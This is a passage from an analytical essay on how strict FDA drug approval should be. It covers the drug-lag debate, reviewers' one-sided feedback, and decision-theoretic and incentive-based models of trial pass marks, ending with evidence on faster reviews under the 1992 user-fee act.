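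Schmidt's remark is also less conclusive than his admirers suggest, because commissioners tend to think that Congress holds too many hearings. According to the Ford Presidential Library, he had spent much of his first year defending the agency against complaints from its own staff. In August 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy heard sworn testimony from ten FDA employees and one former employee (U.S. Senate, *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, 1974). In Kennedy's summary, nobody overruled them when they recommended approving a drug, but managers questioned their judgement when they recommended refusing one, and all of them had ended up in jobs outside their expertise.

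Schmidt and Richard Crout, who ran the Bureau of Drugs, disputed this. Schmidt said that people naturally discuss a recommendation more when they disagree with it. But Crout's own evidence included some reasons for a reviewer to prefer approval. A letter refusing a drug had to list every deficiency, and the company could challenge it in court, whereas an approval letter was easy to write. In the 1960s junior officials could sign refusals, and companies often appealed to the commissioner. Perhaps commissioners worried mostly about Congress, while medical reviewers worried mostly about companies and their own managers. If so, Schmidt's account is true of the top of the agency but does not reliably describe the rest.

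Congress had not ignored the drug lag either. Kennedy opened the hearing by mentioning critics who thought the FDA was too slow and others who thought it was too lax. But what happened next supports Schmidt. An industry witness, Murray Weiner, complained that Americans couldn't get oxprenolol, another British beta-blocker. Senator Gaylord Nelson replied by reading out the FDA's reasons for caution, including a related drug's link to cancer in animals, and asked whether Weiner would overrule the scientists. Nobody at the hearing pressed Schmidt to say how many patients might have benefited.

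In his written statement Schmidt said that in difficult cases the FDA would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". He cited the absence of any major drug disaster in the country since 1962 as evidence that the policy had worked, but an agency that refused every drug would have the same record.

Drug companies know exactly which of their drugs the FDA has refused, but the Cato Institute argues that they rarely protest, for fear of antagonising the agency or alarming investors. Weiner, who was frank about oxprenolol, worked for a company that didn't make it. Going to court was no more attractive. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked for both the government and private clients, wrote in 1970 that not one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it had called a product dangerous.

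### The AIDS protests and the agency's reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter doubts that fear of approving a bad drug alone explains the FDA's behaviour. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that officials are protecting the agency's reputation with several audiences, including Congress, doctors, scientists, companies and patients. An approval is hard to take back without admitting a mistake, so officials have a reason to wait for more information. But delay also damages the agency's reputation if the people waiting for the drug can make themselves heard.

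If Kazman is right that officials are simply afraid of another thalidomide, they should be slow with every drug that carries a similar risk. If Carpenter is right, they should be quicker when patients are organised. In 2002, Carpenter published a study of 450 drugs that the FDA had reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Approval came sooner for diseases that had wealthier patient organisations and more media coverage. The study doesn't prove that campaigning sped up approval, because patients may organise around diseases for which promising drugs are on the way. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if regulators never face consequences for delay.

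AIDS is the clearest case. Patients were mostly young, knew they were dying, and followed experimental drugs closely. In October 1988 a large group of activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, chanting "No more deaths!" The journalist Daniel Henninger writes in *Drug Lag* that newspapers which had supported the agency's caution began to side with the patients. The FDA let doctors treat patients with some drugs before approval, allowed people to import small amounts of unapproved medicines, and began to accept data from trials run by community clinics.

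The demonstration can't have caused all of this. Nineteen months earlier, in March 1987, the FDA had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, after a 107-day review, and it had already begun to relax its rules on experimental drugs. But patients had been campaigning throughout, and officials later said the patients had changed them. One official interviewed for *The Political Economy of 'Innovative' Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era* (Davis and Abraham, 2013) said that "you can protect people to death", and that people with HIV had made the agency see it.

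Davis and Abraham are sceptical of this story. They note that Britain, Sweden and Germany also sped up drug approval around the same time, with little or no pressure from patients. In Britain the government made its drug regulator wholly dependent on fees from companies, which wanted faster decisions in return. Average processing time fell from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993. Davis and Abraham also question whether the FDA was to blame for earlier delays. In 1980 Congress's auditors examined 27 applications that had been waiting for more than three years and concluded that they were incomplete, and the companies agreed.

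Visible patients can also win approval for a drug on evidence that reviewers consider too weak. In 2016 the Cato Institute criticised the FDA for withholding eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial had only 12 patients, and an advisory committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that it wasn't well controlled. Families campaigned hard, and that September a senior official overruled the reviewers and approved the drug.

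### What a reviewer never finds out

Even if reviewers were blamed equally for approving bad proposals and rejecting good ones, they would still learn more from approvals than from refusals. Their feedback is one-sided because they learn how approved proposals turn out but not what would have happened to rejected ones. For example, Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that more than half of the drugs introduced between 1976 and 1985 had side effects that came to light only after approval, when doctors used the drugs.

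Three computer scientists, David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long, studied this situation in *Apple Tasting* (2000). A learner looks at one apple after another and decides whether to taste each. Tasting a bad apple is a mistake, and so is passing up a good one, but only tasting reveals which kind it was. In the usual version of such a problem, the learner finds out the right answer every time and so learns from each mistake. For many problems, the total number of mistakes then provably never exceeds some limit. An apple taster who passes up a good apple learns nothing and may make the same mistake with every similar apple. Helmbold and his colleagues found a way to limit these mistakes by occasionally tasting apples that look bad, but the maximum they could guarantee still grows with the square root of the number of apples, so four times as many apples allow about twice as many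 mistakes.

A small example shows how a reviewer can get stuck rejecting a type of proposal that is mostly good. Suppose 60 per cent of type A proposals and 30 per cent of type B proposals are good, but the reviewer doesn't know this. The reviewer approves five of each as a trial, then keeps approving a type only while more than half of its approved proposals have turned out well.

By good luck, four of the first five type B proposals turn out well, so the reviewer keeps approving them. Only three of the next nine turn out well. The record is now 7 out of 14, which is no longer more than half, so the reviewer stops approving type B. By bad luck, only one of the first five type A proposals turns out well. The reviewer stops approving type A immediately, so its record stays at one in five. If 50 type A proposals arrive each year, the reviewer will refuse 30 good ones to avoid 20 bad ones, and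 will never see evidence against doing so.

This reviewer is neither careless nor prejudiced. If 60 per cent of type A proposals succeed, about 32 per cent of reviewers who followed the same rule would see two or fewer successes in the first five and give up on type A straight after the trial run. Others would give up later after some bad luck.

FDA reviewers have more information than this, because every application comes with trials, but they don't learn whether their standard was right. If they refuse every drug with one good trial and one disappointing one, they won't find out how many of those drugs work. Crout told the U.S. Senate that the FDA eventually approved most applications and rarely refused one permanently, since a company could come back with better evidence. Tabarrok therefore overstates the difference when he says that doctors go on testing approved drugs and find the bad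 ones, while wrongful rejections are almost never corrected. His claim about rejections is truer of drugs that companies decide not to develop, because nobody applies for their approval.

Refusing a drug also reduces the chance of finding other uses for it. The FDA never approved levamisole as a treatment for worms, on the ground that doctors already had adequate ones. Kazman suspected that officials actually feared doctors would give it to cancer patients, but his only evidence was that reports of its effects on the immune system were circulating at the time. Researchers elsewhere kept studying it and found that it seemed to help against colon cancer, and the FDA approved it for that in 1990. Doctors later switched to a better combination, so the loss from the earlier refusal was probably modest. Researchers rarely know even this much about a drug the FDA turned down.

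Using the results of approved cases to estimate how rejected ones would have turned out can be misleading. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the "selective labels" problem in 2017. Outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that someone let through, and that person may have used information that isn't in the records. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and a judge releases the one whose family has come to court. If the released defendant later turns up for trial, a researcher with only the files would conclude that the jailed one would have turned up too, and could therefore count too many wrongful rejections. Anyone who assumes that refused drugs were as good as approved ones with similar trial results could make the same mistake.

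### Following up rejected cases

Researchers can sometimes find out what happened to a rejected case if another reviewer accepted it. Scientific papers are convenient for this because authors can submit a paper to another journal after one rejects it.

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015) obtained the records of 1,008 papers submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted about 6 per cent of them. Eventually 808 of the papers were published, and the researchers compared their citation counts. On the whole the editors had judged well. Papers they rejected without review went on to get fewer citations than reviewed papers, and papers with better reviews got more. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

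Missing all 14 of the most-cited papers is less damning than it sounds, because a lottery that accepted 6 per cent of the papers would also have missed them all about two times in five. Leading journals have little space and must refuse a lot of good work. The study does suggest that the editors' ability to sort ordinary papers from weak ones didn't extend to picking out the very best. Citations are an imperfect measure, since papers in famous journals attract more of them, but this bias makes the 14 more impressive because they did well without that help.

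The second study used differences between judges. In New York City, a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial. Under the law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. A wrongful rejection here means jailing someone who would have come back, which nobody can observe directly.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined about 555,000 bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Which judge a defendant faced depended largely on the court's schedule, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict judges release 70 of every 100 defendants and 10 of them fail to return, while lenient judges release 83 and 13 fail to return. If the lenient judges release everyone the strict ones would, they release 13 more people, of whom only three fail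 to return. For every 100 defendants, the strict judges therefore jail at least 10 who would have come back.

The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so that every outcome was on record, and let the algorithm choose whom else to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges. It prevented more missed appearances than those judges did. The stricter judges had jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most risky. Judges released almost half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to return.

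In a wider simulation, the algorithm could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed appearances, or reduced missed appearances by up to 25 per cent while jailing the same number. These figures are less reliable than the direct comparison between judges because they depend on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done if released. But that comparison provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail.

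The United States has no second, more lenient drug regulator whose decisions could be compared with the FDA's. The nearest substitute is a regulator in another country, which is why comparisons with Britain played such a large part in the argument over the drug lag. If every regulator refuses a drug, or its maker never finishes testing it, no such comparison is possible.

### When wrongful approvals are invisible too

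Wrongful approvals often go unnoticed, though critics of the FDA usually assume otherwise. A drug that does nothing produces no symptoms of its own, and patients who would have been better off with another treatment have no reason to suspect this. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 and, as Schmidt told the Senate, took more than 700 products off the market because there was no good evidence that they worked. Some had been on sale for decades.

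One of Schmidt's examples was diethylstilbestrol, or DES, which doctors gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. A controlled trial had shown by 1953 that it didn't work, but many doctors went on prescribing it. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. They found the connection because this cancer is so rare in young women that a handful of cases at one hospital made them look for a cause.

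Rare illnesses are much easier to trace to a cause than common ones. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu. The vaccine gave about one in 100,000 of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Doctors noticed, and officials stopped the programme within about ten weeks.

The painkiller Vioxx was far more dangerous. Merck began selling it in 1999, mainly as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In a large trial published the next year, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. Merck then tested Vioxx against a placebo in about 2,600 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Those on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.8 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew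 the drug in September 2004. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The extra risk from Vioxx was several hundred times that of the swine flu vaccine, yet it took five years to establish. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra heart attack or stroke every three years, among patients who were often old enough to have one anyway. The victims were as anonymous as people who die waiting for a drug, but a trial could show how many there were because people were taking Vioxx.

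If the FDA had refused Vioxx in 1999, that trial would probably never have taken place. Critics would have had the earlier results, in which the drug halved serious stomach complications. Using Kazman's method, they could have taken half of the 10,000 to 20,000 annual deaths from ulcers, multiplied by five years, and accused the agency of causing 25,000 to 50,000 deaths by 2004. Nobody would have had the evidence to show the refusal was right.

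## How strict an approval rule should be

A reviewer has to decide before anyone knows whether a drug is another Vioxx or another timolol. How sure the reviewer should be before approving a drug depends on how much good it would do if it works and how much harm it would do if it doesn't.

Let p be the probability that a proposal is good, B the benefit of approving a good one and L the loss from approving a bad one. Both B and L are relative to the next-best alternative. Approval is then worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and refusal is worth nothing, so the reviewer should approve when

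pB > (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the approval bar. Suppose a good drug would save 10 lives. If a bad one would kill one person, the bar is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If a bad one would kill 1,000 people, the bar is 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent.

A regulator with a 9 per cent bar could approve many bad drugs and still be making the right decisions. Most of the drugs that only just clear the bar will be bad, but of 11 such drugs, ten would cause one death each and the other would save ten lives, so approving all 11 would break even.

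The rule gives equal weight to a death caused by a bad drug and a death caused by the lack of a good one. Someone who thinks officials are more responsible for harm from drugs they approve than for harm from rejecting good ones can multiply L by some factor. In the first example, counting each death from a bad drug twice raises the bar from 9 to 17 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would mean counting each of those deaths 990 times. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is worth more when a mistake would be irreversible.

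### From probabilities to trial results

By convention, the FDA limits the false-positive rate, a useless drug's chance of passing a trial by luck, to 2.5 per cent. It doesn't state its standard as a probability that a drug works. The share of approved drugs that are useless is a different figure, and both it and the share of refusals that are mistaken depend on the mix of drugs tested.

Suppose firms test 200 drugs in trials that pass 90 per cent of working drugs and 2.5 per cent of useless ones. If 100 of the drugs work, 90 of those will pass along with two or three useless ones, so about 97 per cent of the drugs that pass will work. If only 20 work, 18 will pass along with four or five useless ones, and the share falls to 80 per cent.

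A drug that barely passes is less likely to work than these averages suggest. In such a trial, a working drug is three times as likely as a useless one to score exactly at the pass mark. If half the drugs tested work, a drug with that result has a 75 per cent chance of working. By the rule above, a 75 per cent threshold is right when a wrongful approval does three times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. If only a tenth of the drugs work, a drug with the same result has a 25 per cent chance of working. The same pass mark is then right only when a wrongful rejection does three times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

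Statisticians have long known that they could set error rates by weighing wrongful approvals against wrongful rejections. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, traces the idea to Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley in the 1960s and early 1970s, and calls the usual rates arbitrary. His example is a trial for restless legs syndrome with 64 patients in each group. The usual design would have a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent and miss 20 per cent of working drugs. If a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the best rates are 3.6 and 15 per cent, so the usual rates aren't far off for a condition like this.

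### A different bar for each disease

For fatal diseases the gap may be much larger. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the best false-positive rate for 25 leading causes of death in the United States. In their trial, n patients receive the new drug and another n receive a placebo or the existing treatment. N is the number of Americans with the disease, c₁ is the harm that side effects do to each patient, and c₂ is the harm to each patient of going without a working drug. The harms they count, measured in lost health, are as follows.

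| | If the FDA refuses | If the FDA approves | Cost of running the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug has side effects but no benefit | 0 | N × c₁ | n × c₁ |
| Drug works | N × c₂ | 0 | 0.00004 × n × N × c₂ |

The last column reflects the two ways a trial can harm people. If the drug is useless, the n patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, each extra patient in the trial delays it for everybody. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4 per cent as much harm as refusing the drug altogether.

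Let p₀ be the chance, before the trial, that the drug is useless and p₁ the chance that it works. If α is the false-positive rate and β the chance of missing a working drug, then

expected cost = p₀ × c₁ × (αN + n) + p₁ × c₂ × N × (β + 0.00004n)

Lowering the pass mark reduces the chance of rejecting an effective drug (β) but increases the chance of approving an ineffective one (α). Enlarging the trial reduces both, but requires more patients. Montazerhodjat and Lo found the combination of pass mark and trial size with the lowest expected cost.

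They took c₂ from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

A year with mild anaemia counts as 0.005 of a year lost, a year with untreated terminal cancer as 0.519, and a death as 1. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula applied to the harmful effects of medical treatment gives 0.07. The analysis used this value as c₁ for every drug and assumed that each drug had an even chance of working.

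| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-positive rate | Working drugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| A conventional trial, for comparison | – | 1,150 | 2.5% | 15% |

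Suppose firms test 100 working drugs and 100 useless ones for pancreatic cancer. A conventional trial would pass 85 working drugs and two or three useless ones, while the trial in the top row would pass 99 and 28. Patients would get 14 more working drugs and 25 more useless ones. Each working drug is worth 0.71 per patient and each useless one does 0.07 of harm, so the extra working drugs would add about 10 and the extra useless ones would take away about 2. For prostate cancer, the gain from the same change would be only 0.7, because a working drug is worth just 0.05.

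These results agree with the simple rule. For pancreatic cancer the bar is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or 9 per cent, as in the first example. For prostate cancer it is about 58 per cent. The bars differ partly because existing treatments for the two cancers differ, and the severity figures already include the effect of those treatments.

The conventional 2.5 per cent was stricter than the best rate for 20 of the 25 diseases. It was laxer for prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which together account for about 74 million of the 97 million cases on the list. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise the FDA as too cautious or too lax without specifying the burden of the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the later journal version,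 gives best rates of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

The comparison assumes that the FDA relies on one trial. When it required two, a useless drug had about a 0.06 per cent chance of passing both, far below the best rate for any of the 25 diseases. On this model, requiring two trials was too strict for all of them, and the standard became too lax for some only when the FDA began to accept one.

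### How much depends on the assumptions

The 27.9 per cent figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on its assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo report the first two rows of the table below. The rest come from changing one assumption in their formula and recalculating the best trial.

| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| As published, with a 50% chance that the drug works | 27.9% |
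| 60% chance that the drug works | 51.2% |
| 30% chance | about 11% |
| 10% chance | about 4% |
| Side effects three times as bad | about 9% |
| A working drug relieves a tenth of the burden | about 4% |

They justify even odds by the principle that doctors should assign patients to a trial at random only if they are unsure which treatment is better. But they concede that the FDA often has more information than this assumes. The agency's guide for patients gives a success rate of 25 to 30 per cent for Phase 3 trials. If those trials pass 90 per cent of working drugs and 2.5 per cent of useless ones, only about three in ten of the drugs tested work. The share is probably lower for pancreatic cancer, where most trials have failed.

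If drugs have a 60 per cent chance of success, approving all of them without a trial would give an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.07, or 0.028 per patient. The trial with a 51.2 per cent false-positive rate would give a loss of about 0.031, mostly because it would delay the drugs that work. On these assumptions, the formula implies that the FDA should abolish trials for pancreatic cancer. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the best trial is only slightly better than none.

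Using a single figure of 0.07 for side effects hides large differences between drugs. Many cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment, while a well-tolerated tablet may do much less harm than that figure implies. If the figure for a prostate cancer drug were 0.01, the best false-positive rate would rise from 1.2 to about 10 per cent, so side effects can affect the best rate as much as the disease does. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that early trials could supply a separate figure for each drug.

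The average severity of a disease can also mislead. Prostate cancer has a low figure of 0.05 because millions of men live with a slow-growing form, but a man whose cancer has spread is in much the same position as a patient with pancreatic cancer. A rate of 1.2 per cent would be far too strict for a drug meant only for men like him. The burden study had no separate figures for such groups.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a drug either works or does nothing. Refusing a working drug causes a loss equal to the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured everyone. Yet the model's trials are designed to detect a small effect, an eighth of the normal variation between patients. Erlotinib, for example, which the FDA approved for pancreatic cancer in 2005, extended median survival by less than two weeks. If a working drug relieves only a tenth of the burden, the best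 false-positive rate is about 4 per cent. If it is also true that only 30 per cent of the candidates work, the best rate is about 2.4 per cent, almost exactly the conventional rate.

Some drugs both help and harm, as Vioxx did, and others shorten patients' lives. The model leaves out drugs that do more harm than good, and including them would call for a stricter approval rule. Grieve has extended the method to a range of possible effects, which partly solves this problem.

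The argument for varying the approval threshold between drugs is therefore stronger than the argument for any particular figure. If two drugs have similar side effects and similar chances of working, it makes sense to accept weaker evidence for the one that would do more good. Whether the threshold for pancreatic cancer should be 4 per cent or 28 per cent depends on estimates that nobody has yet made carefully.

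### A looser bar attracts worse candidates

Montazerhodjat and Lo treat the mix of good and bad drugs as fixed. But firms consider the pass mark when they decide which drugs to test, so lowering it can change the mix. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models that decision, building on work by Aleksey Tetenov.

In their model, the regulator announces a false-positive rate, α. The firm knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and can either drop it or spend C on a trial. If the trial succeeds, the firm earns R. A worthless drug passes by luck with probability α, so testing one earns the firm αR − C on average, which is a profit whenever α is greater than C/R.

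Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion, so C/R is 5 per cent. Firms have 1,000 candidate drugs. They consider ten promising, of which eight work, and they know the other 990 are worthless.

If the FDA sets the false-positive rate at 1.25 per cent, testing a useless candidate loses $37.5 million on average, so firms test only the ten promising ones. Most of the eight working drugs pass, and there is about a 1 in 40 chance that a useless one does. If the FDA raises the rate to 6 per cent, testing a useless candidate earns $10 million on average, so firms test all 1,000. About 60 useless drugs pass by luck. Even if all eight working drugs also pass, about 60 of the 68 approved drugs are useless.

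Firms have plenty of poor drug candidates to choose from. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that firms abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug that enters Phase 3.

A rate just below C/R would keep out firms that know their drugs are worthless, but not firms that are too hopeful about theirs. So Bates and colleagues suggest about a quarter of C/R, which is 1.25 per cent in this example. A firm won't run a trial unless it has at least a 5 per cent chance of approval, since otherwise it would expect to lose money. At most 1.25 percentage points of that chance can come from a useless drug passing by luck, so at least three quarters of approved drugs must work. Bates and colleagues accept that up to a quarter may not, because they think wrongful rejections usually harm society more than wrongful approvals.

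The same limit holds even if the firms' own estimates are wrong, as long as firms as a group aren't losing money on their trials, which is easier for an outsider to check than what they believe. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) refines the calculation, which lowers the limit in this example from 25 to about 24 per cent. It also allows for firms that dislike risk, which are less likely to gamble on a doubtful drug.

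On these figures, the old two-trial standard was stricter than necessary for most drugs. Among drugs that would earn $1 billion, it ensured that at most 1.25 per cent of approvals went to ineffective ones. But for a drug that would earn $100 billion, a firm could expect to make $13 million by testing an ineffective candidate. If the FDA relied only on one trial at the 2.5 per cent significance level, testing an ineffective candidate would be profitable for any drug that could earn more than $2 billion. The confirmatory evidence the FDA now asks for is therefore very important.

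The two models can give very different answers for the same drug. For lung cancer, Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend a false-positive rate of 14.6 per cent. If a successful lung cancer drug would earn $10 billion, the other model's limit of a quarter of C/R is 0.125 per cent, more than 100 times stricter. The looser rate would be right only if firms kept submitting the same drugs, but at that rate a firm could expect to make about $1.4 billion by testing a worthless one. A regulator could reduce this incentive by making early approval less valuable. Some of the same researchers have described a scheme of staged partial approvals that would do this.

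Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their model may exaggerate the danger because it assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one. Insurers may refuse to pay for a useless drug, and patients may sue. If it earned only $200 million, testing it would lose money at any false-positive rate below 25 per cent. But the DES case suggests that a regulator can't rely on the market to spot a useless drug quickly. Trial costs are also uncertain, with published estimates ranging from $20 million to $291 million.

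In this model, the cost of a trial helps to keep out bad drugs. If a reform halved that cost from $50 million to $25 million, more good drugs would be worth testing, but the highest safe false-positive rate would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Reformers who want both cheaper trials and a looser standard may find that each makes the other riskier. If applying costs almost nothing, as it may for a plan written by AI, the reviewer needs another way to keep out bad proposals, especially if the planner learns which plans pass.

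### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA took a step towards this way of thinking with *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with a probability based on what they already know, called the prior, and update it with the trial's results. They can then report the probability that the drug works.

The draft describes three ways to decide whether a Bayesian trial has succeeded. One is for the sponsor to set the threshold so that an ineffective drug still has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, which keeps the old standard. Another is to require a high enough probability that the drug's effect exceeds some minimum. The FDA's example is a drug with a 98 per cent probability of being effective. Under the simple rule, 98 per cent would be the right threshold only if a wrongful approval did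 49 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

The third way is to choose the pass mark that minimises the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and refusing effective ones. The sponsor could also consider how serious the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed essentially this in 2015.

But the FDA doesn't say how harmful either mistake is or suggest a looser rate for any disease. The draft covers how a sponsor shows that a trial has met its goal, and the agency still bases its final decision on all the evidence. Trials with conventional statistics keep the 2.5 per cent criterion. To depart from it in a Bayesian trial, a sponsor needs the agency's agreement and must justify its prior. If similar drugs have repeatedly failed, the prior might be sceptical, and the new drug would need stronger results to pass.

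The FDA has used Bayesian methods before. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, which prevents repeated bowel infections, after a Phase 3 analysis that included data from an earlier trial. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a law firm's commentary, describes their previous role in the main trials of drugs as limited. The change may matter most for children and people with rare diseases, because there are often too few patients for a large conventional trial.

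The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods isn't binding. Comments were open until 13 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials*. *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader, still called it a draft in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

Much will depend on who chooses the prior. Under the draft, the sponsor proposes it, and the sponsor has a reason to be optimistic. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring what a firm believes from its willingness to pay for a trial. Montazerhodjat and Lo would rather the FDA form its own view, because it sees every company's confidential results, including those for failed drugs.

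## What happened when drug approval was made faster

Nobody can work out from models how strict the FDA should be, because the figures the models depend on haven't been measured. But Congress and the agency have loosened the rules several times since the 1980s, and each change is a rough test of whether the old rule was too strict. If it was, patients should have gained more from extra drugs or earlier access than they lost from extra mistaken approvals. A rise in safety problems doesn't by itself show that a change did more harm than good, since even the best rule lets some harmful drugs through.

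The tests are rough because the FDA usually moves fastest on new kinds of drug for very sick people, who have more bad outcomes whatever they take. The changes also differ, because accepting less evidence lowers the standard for approval, while shortening a review does not if reviewers do the same work in less time.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA spends the money on reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90 per cent of applications within a deadline of six months for "priority" drugs, which seemed to offer a real advance, and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it risked losing the fees. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* cites an estimate that review times fell from 24.2 months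 in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002, and that the act caused about two thirds of the fall.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the benefit of faster approval with the harm it might have done. They used sales to estimate how much patients and firms gained from having drugs earlier. If a year of life is worth $100,000, the gain equalled 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the largest plausible harm, they blamed the act for all the harm from drugs that firms submitted in its first ten years and later withdrew as unsafe, which came to about 56,000 years of life lost. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion and the cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

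The gain includes the firms' extra profits, though. Patients' share in the 2008 paper was $7–20 billion, or 70,000 to 200,000 years of life, so at the bottom of the range they gained only slightly more than the 56,000 years they could have lost at most. The method also assumes, as Peltzman's did, that what people pay for a drug is a good guide to how much it helps them, and it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. But a slower review would probably have approved many of the withdrawn drugs too, in which case 56,000 is much too high. I think the act did more good than harm, though the headline figures make the margin look more certain than it is.

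### Did faster reviews miss more side effects?

In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) also looked for harm from drugs that stayed on the market. For 310 new drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, she counted the serious reactions reported to the FDA in each drug's first two years, adjusting for how many people took the drug, what conditions they had, and whether it was already on sale abroad. According to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, a federal agency that helped fund the work, a review ten months shorter was associated with 12 per cent more serious reactions and 11 per cent more deaths.

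The reports included 17,797 deaths. If faster review was the cause, making every review ten months longer would have prevented roughly 1,800 of them, but patients would have waited ten more months for all 310 drugs.

Grabowski and Wang studied drugs launched between 1992 and 2002 and found no link between review time and serious reactions after adjusting for other factors. Both studies took account of how novel a drug was and whether patients abroad had used it first, so neither factor explains why their results differ. There were several hundred drugs and many factors to adjust for, so modest differences in the data or the method may be enough to make an effect of this size appear or disappear.

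Grabowski and Wang found that drugs caused more reported adverse reactions when they reached the United States soon after other countries than when they arrived later. Until the mid-1990s most new drugs went on sale in Europe first, and American regulators learned from European patients' experience. Trials miss rare side effects, which tend to appear in the first patients to take a drug once it is on sale. Some of the extra harm to Americans may therefore have been harm that Europeans would otherwise have suffered.

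Olson had earlier calculated that patients gained more years of life from getting priority drugs sooner than they lost to the extra reactions. According to *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014), she found that the reactions cancelled 8 per cent of the gain, or 11 per cent if 30 per cent of reactions went unreported. That adjustment may be far too small. If doctors reported only one reaction in ten, the reactions would cancel about 80 per cent of the gain by the same arithmetic. But doctors also report deaths that the drug didn't cause, so the true figure could be higher or lower than hers.

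### The rush before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. FDA staff found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. In the corrected figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or came off the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others.

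About 13 near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 11 of the rest. If the near-deadline drugs had done as well as the others, four or five of them would have had such problems, so the result depends on about nine drugs. Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five warnings in the original data, though he said the FDA's own records were also missing some.

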